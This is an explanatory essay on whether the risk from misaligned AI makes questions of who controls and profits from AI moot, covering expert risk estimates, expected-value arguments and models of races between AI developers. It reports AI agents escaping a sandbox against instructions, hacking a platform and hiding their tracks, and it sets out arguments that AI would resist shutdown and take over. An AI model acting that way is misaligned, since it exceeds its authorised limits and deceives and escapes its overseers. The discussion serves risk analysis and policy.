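# Whether questions of who benefits from AI matter if misaligned AI disempowers everyone

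## The two dangers and the terms of the dispute

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do anything a person can do, and some expect to go well beyond that. In public debate about where this might lead, two dangers come up repeatedly. AI systems might escape everyone's control, including their makers', and kill people or take over the world. Or they might do exactly what their owners want and leave a few people with wealth and power that nobody else can check. People disagree about how these dangers relate, because some think that if AI threatens to kill or subdue everyone, there is little point in arguing over who profits from it.

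### Alignment and superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Those tasks include economic, scientific and military work, according to *The Problem* (2025), an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the subject for two decades. Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026.

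Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that some person or group intends. The goals need not be good, and the definition doesn't specify whose they are. An AI that faithfully helped a dictator hunt down opponents would be aligned to the dictator. Other writers use the word more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as wanting alignment between machine objectives and human values, which makes the question of whose values part of the engineering problem. The narrower definition keeps the two separate. Without it, the dispute would be hard to state, because the dispute is largely about how much it matters whose goals an AI serves.

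A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write an AI's goals directly. They set up a training process that adjusts a huge network of numbers until the network's behaviour scores well, and more than one set of goals can produce the same good scores. MIRI compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end well enough until junk food was invented. MIRI also distinguishes two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that stays safe when a very powerful system pursues it, and inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI's researchers consider inner alignment more basic and think the field is nowhere near solving it.

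MIRI argues that a wrong goal could easily lead an AI system into conflict with people. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources. A capable enough system would therefore tend to resist shutdown and correction whatever its goal, even if it had no hatred of humans.

People can find it hard to agree on whether an AI system was misaligned, even after seeing what it did. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that they did so against explicit instructions to stay off the web, and tried to cover their tracks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagreed in *AI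 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), saying that the agents did exactly what their operators asked and that the engineers had built a leaky enclosure. Both accounts may be partly right. A system given a task and a restriction can complete the task by violating the restriction, and whether one then blames the system's goals or the enclosure is partly a matter of emphasis.

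### Losing influence and losing lives

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and their society. It might involve many deaths or none. Chin and colleagues make the idea more exact by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts the things they depend on badly enough, and one group can lose control while another keeps it. The same paper summarises three routes to disempowerment from a 2024 article by Bales, of which only the first looks much like a robot takeover in a film: AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or take the leading part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

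Christiano defined AI takeover in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge on Earth, as humans are today. A person who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would have no more chance of succeeding than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly after it. Even if they did not, he said, takeover would more or less end human self-determination.

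How many people would die if misaligned AI took over is a separate question. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now living. He argues that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans or tearing up the biosphere for materials. But he reckons that sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough for it to spare them, and he thinks an AI is about 85 percent likely to have such a preference, or some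 outside incentive to act as if it did.

Greenblatt then estimates that industrial growth adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The rest of the risk comes from AI that actively aims to kill people and from killing during the takeover. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die anyway, which brings the expected toll to around half. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would push the toll far higher. Greenblatt doubts that the size of the toll should change what anyone does, since the survivors of a takeover would be disempowered in any case.

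### Who gains and who decides

The distributional question is who gains and who loses wealth, power and safety because of AI. The control question is who decides whether, how and how fast anyone builds it, and whose instructions it follows.

Who owns a company's shares is a distributional question, separate from the question of control, which is who can order the company to stop. Suppose a firm is halfway through training a powerful new model, and its shareholders include its engineers and a teachers' pension fund. If the model sells well, they all get richer, but a retired teacher can't call the firm and halt the training. The board of directors can, even if no director owns a single share. A court, a government agency, or a founder whose shares carry extra votes may also be able to.

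The people who profit from AI need not be the people who control it. A government could pay every citizen an equal share of the profits and leave all the decisions to one chief executive, or it could put the decisions to a public vote while the profits went to a few investors. In practice, company shares usually carry votes and money buys influence, so profits and control tend to go together. Someone who owns no shares and has no say can still be harmed by a dangerous model, so the distributional question covers risks as well as income.

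### How likely informed people think catastrophe is

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in the field's slang, run from about zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 percent, with LeCun, at effectively zero. The figures in between are hard to compare because people are often estimating different events over different periods.

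Christiano's figures are for takeover. In the Toronto lectures he said there was a high risk of it within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. He hopes governments will step in and make the real number lower. He told Patel that the risk for the coming year alone looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. These estimates are notable because he sits on the board of a leading AI company. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he took the seat, he wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

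In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Jacobin and many other outlets reported the post. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He is worried about future models and called the risk from existing ones "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites the BBC.

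The two men's estimates, ten percent and even odds, may be closer than they look. Multiplying an even chance of takeover by Greenblatt's one-in-four chance that extinction follows gives about one in eight. This is only a rough check, because the periods differ and Christiano's even odds assume full speed. Still, it shows how much of an apparent disagreement can come from the choice between "takeover" and "extinction".

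MIRI's leadership gives one of the higher estimates. In 2025 they put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Other well-known figures give lower numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent for extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25 percent in 2025 for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase need not mean extinction, and the word "doom" also covers people using AI to make biological weapons, which is not an alignment failure. The numbers are also not very stable. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent.

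LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He expects developers to build AI gradually and correct it as they go, countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, but grants that it carries many real risks and is already causing harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they liken it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming agents.

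Surveys of larger groups give lower numbers than the alarmed insiders do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of experts who answered in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Even with rapid progress, their median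 for a catastrophe by 2030 was 1 percent.

That last number is far from Christiano's estimate of about even odds. Part of the gap comes from the difference between the questions, since a takeover might kill fewer than a tenth of humanity and a catastrophe might not involve a takeover. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face break-in. But most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from mistakes with it.

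Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found much the same when they used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but disagree about forecasts and about what causes what. The study covers only one podcast's guests, but if the finding holds more widely, evidence could narrow the range of views, which it could not do if the dispute were about values. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, so a sceptic can accept the direction while doubting the predicted dates.

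### The two sides

People who put misaligned AI first include Christiano, Hubinger and the researchers at MIRI. They hold that nobody yet knows how to steer a superintelligence, and many of them want governments and companies to be able to slow or stop its development. Some people who share that fear also make what can be called the mootness claim, that the risk of universal catastrophe makes questions of distribution and control pointless, or at least secondary.

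Their critics focus first on who holds power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep everyone else safe. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, asks why private companies should have such power over the human future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Some critics regard talk of extinction as hype. Others take the danger seriously but argue that who controls AI affects whether the catastrophe happens, and that AI aligned only to a narrow group would also be a catastrophe.

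## The argument that catastrophe makes distribution irrelevant

People who work on AI alignment often hear the question "Aligned with whom?" In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a reply from followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. They complain that they have just explained that AI is about to kill everyone, and the questioner is thinking about "monkey politics". "You're fighting over the poisoned banana!" Yudkowsky and his colleagues have themselves made much the same point in print.

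Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they consider whether well-meaning developers should hurry to stay ahead of worse ones. They answer that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence, because "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." MIRI expects everyone to die whether a company or an army builds it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. The builder of an ordinary weapon can use it against rivals, but MIRI thinks superintelligence would be more like a bomb that goes off at an unpredictable moment and kills everyone, including its maker. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky had already urged governments to stop framing AI as a conflict between nations, since "we all live or die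 as one".

These statements all depend on a claim about engineering. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult because he thinks present techniques are not on course to produce even a powerful system that isn't almost certain to kill "literally everyone". That is a lower bar than giving a machine exactly the right human values. If he is right, a tyrant who tried to build an obedient superintelligence would fail just as a philanthropist would, and both would die. If he is wrong, and a developer could make a superintelligence pursue chosen goals, it would matter a great deal who chose them.

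Carlsmith has some sympathy with the complaint about the banana. He grants that the question of whose values AI serves "won't matter if we all end up dead", and he calls it "race-spurring", since people who fear a rival's values have a reason to build faster. He uses a comparison from the television series *Game of Thrones*, in which an army of the dead invades and Queen Cersei stays at home to secure the throne for her own family. He doesn't want anyone to behave like her, but he also notices that casting AIs as the invading army assumes much of what the economist Robin Hanson disputes. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is still worth asking whether humans' values differ enough from one another to cause a similar problem.

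### Three readings of the claim

People who say that catastrophe makes distribution irrelevant can mean different things. The conditional reading is that it won't matter who owned what if the catastrophe happens. The priority reading is that preventing the catastrophe should come before arguing about shares. The dismissal reading is that people can set aside questions of control and benefit altogether.

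The conditional reading is close to trivial. Nobody in this dispute thinks that a majority stake in an AI company would be worth much to someone who died in the catastrophe. But distribution still matters to people before any catastrophe, since someone who loses a job to AI this year still has to pay rent.

The dismissal reading doesn't follow from the conditional reading. If the banana is poisoned, a large piece is no better than a small one, but it still matters which monkey is holding it, since one might throw it away and another might pass it round. If the banana turns out not to be poisoned, the monkeys will care about their shares.

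The inference also fails if catastrophe is certain. Someone who was sure that everyone would die whatever anybody did would have no reason to work on prevention. The only open question would be how people live until then, which is partly a question of distribution. The claim that catastrophe makes distribution irrelevant is interesting only if catastrophe is likely and people can still do something about it.

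### The two assumptions behind dismissal

A simple formula helps to show what the dismissal reading needs. Let c stand for an arrangement of control: one company far ahead, say, or several companies racing, or an international agency that can order them all to stop. Let p(c) be the probability of catastrophe under that arrangement. Let D(c) be the value of the future if people avoid catastrophe, on a scale from 0 for a worthless future to 1 for the best that humanity could realistically reach. If catastrophe also counts as 0, the expected value of the future is

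V(c) = (1 − p(c)) × D(c)

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, multiplies the same two factors without the c and calls them Surviving and Flourishing. Failing to survive, in his sense, means a near-total loss of value this century, so it includes permanent disempowerment by a valueless AI even if some people stay alive.

The conditional reading is already built into the formula, because everyone's share of a catastrophe is worth zero. But that zero tells us nothing about how p or D changes with c. To reach the dismissal reading, p has to be about the same whoever is in control, and D has to be good enough whoever is in control. (Strictly, it would do if D were the same under every arrangement, even a bad one. But if every possible ruler would be terrible, that is hardly a reason to relax about who rules.)

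Critics dispute both assumptions. Against the first, they argue that p depends on c, for instance because developers who fear losing a race take less care. Against the second, they argue that D could be very low under the wrong people. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that researchers solve alignment and AI reliably does what its operators want. It predicts that AI would give those operators immense power by removing their need for other people, and that this could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before.

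Yudkowsky and Soares defend only part of the first assumption. They argue that p is close to 1 whoever *builds* superintelligence. But the control question also covers who can stop the builders, and MIRI thinks that matters. It estimates a very high chance of extinction if governments do not respond aggressively, so it evidently expects the probability to depend on what they do. It also wants an "off switch" for advanced AI development, which would require governments to identify the developers, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on a chain of command for ordering a shutdown. Who would head that chain of command, and whether rival countries would obey them, are questions about control, and MIRI's plan can't work until someone answers them.

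A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We're all in this together*, comes closer to dismissing distribution entirely. It argues that the head of OpenAI would die like everyone else if alignment failed and wouldn't get a much better utopia if it succeeded. It concludes that money and power would be useless beyond the next five years or so, except for influencing whether someone solves alignment in time. That exception is large, because if the head of OpenAI has such influence, p depends on who holds the job.

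The remark about utopia restates the second assumption in plain words. If everyone would get much the same good future from an aligned superintelligence, nobody needs to fight over who commands it. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, another LessWrong post (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), defends a version of this. It argues that most people are basically good when their circumstances are good, and that a ruler with secure power and a loyal superintelligence would be in the best circumstances of all and would probably become a better person over time. The post puts the chance of a very bad outcome between 1 and 10 percent.

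Even that optimistic estimate doesn't support dismissing the question of who benefits very well. Its upper end is close to Evan Hubinger's figure for human extinction within a decade. The two numbers are conditional on different things, since a ruler can misuse a loyal superintelligence only if someone first manages to build one. But a person who regards Hubinger's figure as an emergency can't easily treat a 10 percent chance of a terrible ruler as minor.

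### When prevention should come first

On the priority reading, distribution and control matter, but reducing p is worth more. This claim is more modest than the dismissal reading and much easier to defend, though whether it is true depends on the numbers.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent and the future after survival would be worth half of what it could be, so p = 0.75 and D = 0.5. The expected value is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. Raising D to 0.9 would lift it to 0.225, a gain of 0.10. Cutting p to 0.55 would also lift it to 0.225. So at these odds, a 40-point improvement in the surviving future is worth exactly as much as a 20-point cut in the risk. The balance shifts as the starting risk changes:

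| Starting point | Expected value | Gain from raising D to 0.9 | Gain from cutting p by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.20, D = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.75, D = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| p = 0.95, D = 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

As the risk of catastrophe (p) rises, reducing it by a given amount remains equally valuable, because the gain is the size of the reduction multiplied by D, the value of the future if people survive. Work to improve that future becomes less valuable, because people benefit from it only if they survive. At a risk of 95 percent, such work helps in one case out of twenty. So someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain has a good reason to put prevention first, provided that p and D are independent.

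MacAskill uses much lower odds of catastrophe and reaches the opposite conclusion. He supposes a 20 percent risk and a surviving future worth only a tenth of the best feasible one. Removing the risk entirely would then add 0.02 to the expected value, while perfecting the surviving future would add 0.72, 36 times as much. When he announced the essays in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, he conceded that the argument doesn't hold for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. One reader objected that the odds of survival were far worse than he assumed, and that the people who had thought longest about alignment were the most pessimistic. MacAskill replied that if the surviving future is worth a tenth of the best feasible one, his argument holds as long as the risk is below 90 percent.

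His threshold is right, since on his measure the two problems are equally large when the chance of survival equals D. Just past that threshold, with p at 0.95 and D at 0.1, removing all the risk would add 0.095 and perfecting the surviving future would add 0.045, a ratio of only about two to one. With D at 0.5 instead, the ratio is nineteen to one. The priority reading therefore depends heavily on optimism about D. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI about extinction could still think the other problem is nearly half as big, if they are also pessimistic about what people would do with an aligned superintelligence.

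These comparisons ignore how hard each change would be to achieve. Raising D by 40 points might be much easier than lowering p by 20, or it might be hopeless. If MacAskill's case for improving the future we get if we survive fails, he thinks this is probably why. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, whereas many of the obvious ways to improve the long-run future need regulation, often international. But he also expects fear of death to draw more and more money and attention to survival, which would leave work on improving the long-run future comparatively neglected.

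The best-known version of the priority reading is a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom called Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that this would be a good rule if possible futures were either nearly worthless or extremely good, with almost nothing in between, and nobody could change that. Bostrom gave this picture some support by suggesting that sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill's reader seemed to hold a similar view, expecting a nearly ideal future if people solve alignment and death for everyone if they fail.

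If the picture is accurate, D hardly varies and only p is worth working on. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. They imagine an immortal dictator who learns what would be morally best and doesn't care, or who avoids finding out. In either case, nothing would move that society towards the best path.

They also give a case in which following Maxipok does harm. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government. But if the future was worth 0.5 to begin with, the added safety gains 0.005 and the added authoritarianism loses 0.025. The numbers are invented, and a larger risk, such as 10 percent, would make the government worth having.

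### When risk and value move together

The world government in that example lowers p and D at once, so the two factors are not independent. They may also be connected in ways that nobody chooses. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Phil Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19. The badly run one has a 38 percent risk and a future worth 0.01. The average risk is 20 percent and the average future is worth 0.10, so someone who looked only at the averages would value survival at 0.10.

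But nearly all preventable catastrophes occur in the badly run world. Someone who has just averted one should be 95 percent sure of living there, and should expect a future worth only 0.019. Preventing catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of the value calculated from the averages. MacAskill and Trammell mention an opposing effect: if the same computing power could in principle yield far more capability than it does now, an AI takeover would be likelier and the future after avoiding one would be more valuable. They think this effect is the weaker of the two but call the matter debatable.

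Who controls AI could be part of what makes a world well or badly run, which weakens the mootness claim even at very high risk, where it looks strongest. With p = 0.95 and D = 0.5, raising D to 0.9 gained only 0.02. Suppose instead that moving decisions from a hurried company to a more cautious body only lowered p to 0.90. The expected value would double from 0.025 to 0.05, a larger gain than from raising D. A very high risk therefore makes it less worthwhile to argue about shares, but not about who decides, as long as that choice can change the risk even slightly.

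### Futures worse than nothing, and who counts as "everyone"

So far D has run from 0 to 1, which assumes that any future with survivors is at least as good as none. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* criticises a similar assumption in one of the essays, arguing that people could easily produce futures of negative value. This might happen if a regime used AI to keep vast numbers of people or digital minds in misery. If D is −0.5, cutting p from 0.75 to 0.55 lowers the expected value from −0.125 to −0.225, so preventing the catastrophe does harm. MacAskill's calculations assume that the surviving future is positive on average, although he grants that on some moral views it might be negative in just those worlds where someone had to avert a catastrophe. Anyone who puts prevention first is assuming that D is above zero, which may depend on who ends up in charge.

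The argument also assumes that a catastrophe would leave everyone equally badly off. If Ryan Greenblatt's estimates are roughly right, most AI takeovers would leave survivors, and who survives could depend on where people live or what protection they can afford. Distribution would then still matter to the survivors, although they would have lost their say over the future. MacAskill and Assadi still count it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI keeps some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas.

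They also count a permanent global totalitarian regime, whether or not misaligned AI is involved. This makes p hard to separate from D. MacAskill admits that under his definitions some human coups count as failures to survive while others only lower the value of survival, and that he could not find a better way to divide them. If a coup by people with obedient AI belongs in p, then preventing catastrophe first includes worrying about who controls AI.

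## How competition for the prize raises the risk for everyone

In mathematical models of races between AI developers, the chance of disaster depends on how much better off the winner would be than the losers, even though a disaster would ruin every developer equally and none of them wants one. These results give some reason to doubt that the risk of catastrophe is about the same whoever builds AI and whatever they stand to gain, which anyone who dismisses questions of control has to assume.

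### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster once the winner is determined, because those teams never finish.

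A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team might feel enmity because it would lose money if the winner took the whole market, or because it fears what a rival would do with the power.

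Suppose all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking would give the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while staying behind would give it (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster, even though a disaster would ruin it too. With e = 0.2 and the same lead, it accepts a 50 percent chance. Once its lead is at least as large as e, it can take every precaution and still win.

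With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). When μ is below e, the overall chance of disaster is therefore

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

When μ is equal to e or above it, some leads are large enough for total safety, and the formula needs an extra term:

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

With two teams, μ = 0.5 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk is about 83 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 67 percent, with no change in the technology or in anyone's skill. With five teams and full enmity, the risk is about 92 percent, because the runner-up tends to be closer behind in a larger field.

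The value of μ depends on the technology. If μ is high, skill mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If it is close to zero, cutting corners is the only way to get ahead, and no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ beyond steering research towards approaches that don't reward risk-taking. They are more hopeful about enmity, which teams could reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

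Teams' knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is about 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows even its own. A team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to take a risk for a small gain in speed. Some well-meant transparency therefore looks dangerous, at least when it only tells developers how close their rivals are.

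The model assumes that teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Real people may not behave this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two people repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. The planned comparison found no clear difference in behaviour between the two higher levels of risk. Exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last move, the player's own first move, and whether the player was ahead or behind.

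Pham and colleagues then had AI agents play the game in groups of up to five. The effect of adding rivals varied from one AI model to another, and some agents that could recite the rules still lost track of the state of play. The experiments are only a modest check on the theory, because only the winner can suffer the setback in this game. They don't show how people would play if one developer's mistake could kill everyone.

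### Sharing the prize

If enmity comes partly from money, an agreement to share the money ought to reduce it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to give away much of any extremely large profits, to make the distribution fairer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model to examine how it would affect safety.

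The winner gives away a share τ of the prize and keeps the rest. The money goes to good causes, which the companies may like more or less. Call their dislike of the causes e_wc, on the same scale as enmity, so that 0 means a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. A loser now gets something of value from the winner's donations, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. The pledge has the same effect on the teams' choices as multiplying their enmity by

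(1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc)

In the two-team race with μ = 0.5 and e = 1, suppose the teams like the causes fairly well, so that e_wc = 0.2:

| Share of prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Average payoff for each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 83% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 40% | 0.44 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

(The third row requires the longer risk formula because the pledge lowers effective enmity below μ.) Both teams do better with each larger pledge. They give up money when AI succeeds, but it succeeds much more often. With five teams, a pledge of 0.8 lowers the risk from 92 percent to about 66 percent.

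How much a pledge reduces the risk also depends on what the companies think of the causes that receive the money. If they disliked the causes as much as they disliked a disaster, the multiplier would be 1 and the pledge would achieve nothing. At e_wc = 0.5, a pledge of 0.8 leaves the risk at about 52 percent, compared with 40 percent when they like the causes better. A clause that sent the money to causes the companies considered hostile or wasteful would therefore lose much of its effect on safety.

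These figures show that shares matter even before anyone has dealt with the risk of catastrophe. Here, a promise about how the prize will be shared reduces that risk before anyone has made any money, because it changes what the teams are racing for.

### Would the winner pay?

A company might hope that its rivals will sign the pledge while it stays out. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only if every competitor joins. Each company then has to compare everyone signing with nobody signing, and in the worked example they are all better off if everyone signs. However, a single refusal is enough to stop the pledge from taking effect.

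Bova and colleagues find that companies that sign a pledge early would rarely want to back out once they see who is ahead. In the two-team example, a leader with an average lead of one sixth has an expected payoff of 0.17 without a pledge and 0.59 with a pledge of 0.8. The leader gains because the runner-up has less reason to overtake, and the leader can be more careful. The runner-up's expected payoff also rises, from 0 to about 0.45.

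The pledge is harder to enforce after the race. A winner that has built a safe, immensely valuable AI no longer needs its rivals to be careful. In the example, it gets 0.84 if it gives away four fifths of the prize and 1 if it keeps everything. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company that wealthy might also be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

Doubts about whether the winner would pay would make the race itself more dangerous. If the teams think there is only an even chance that a court will enforce a pledge of 0.8, they will behave as if the pledge were 0.4, and the risk will be about 74 percent instead of 40. A windfall clause therefore depends on some institution that can make the most powerful company in the world hand over most of its money. Bova and colleagues argue that companies have so much to gain from a working clause that they have a strong incentive to find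 a credible way to commit themselves. That seems right, but the incentive doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

### How fast three labs would go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast companies develop AI, whereas in the older model each team makes a single choice about safety. Three companies ("labs") each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that better AI speeds up the research.

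A powerful system adds some risk every month it is in use, and each step up in capability adds more because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of research at the usual 5 percent of computing power removes about 64 percent of the danger at every later stage. Delay is therefore useful if what the labs learn in the extra months reduces the risk by more than the longer exposure adds.

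A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe that starts at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. A lab that speeds up therefore endangers all three companies' stakes but considers only its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality, using economists' term for harm that falls on others.

To see how the incentives combine, ask how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a lab accepted it. If one rule bound all the labs, delay would cost them only a month's wait for their money, and a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough. (These percentages measure accumulated hazard, which is not quite the same as probability.) A lab acting alone counts a third of the danger it creates, so it needs three times as much, 0.75 percent. A month's delay also worsens its odds of winning, which adds another 7.5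 percent. With N labs, the full hurdle is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the main scenario N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3 percent. A racing lab would turn down many delays that the three labs together would gladly accept.

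| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, with speed making no difference to who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

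Three racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk, while under a common rule they would take 69 months and run a 5.8 percent risk. That rule, shown in the last row, maximizes the labs' combined payoffs without counting losses to the rest of humanity. Even a cartel that cared only about its shareholders would therefore go far more slowly than its members do when they race.

In the earlier formula for expected value, with D at 0.5, switching from racing to the common rule would raise the result from 0.125 to about 0.47 without making the surviving future any better.

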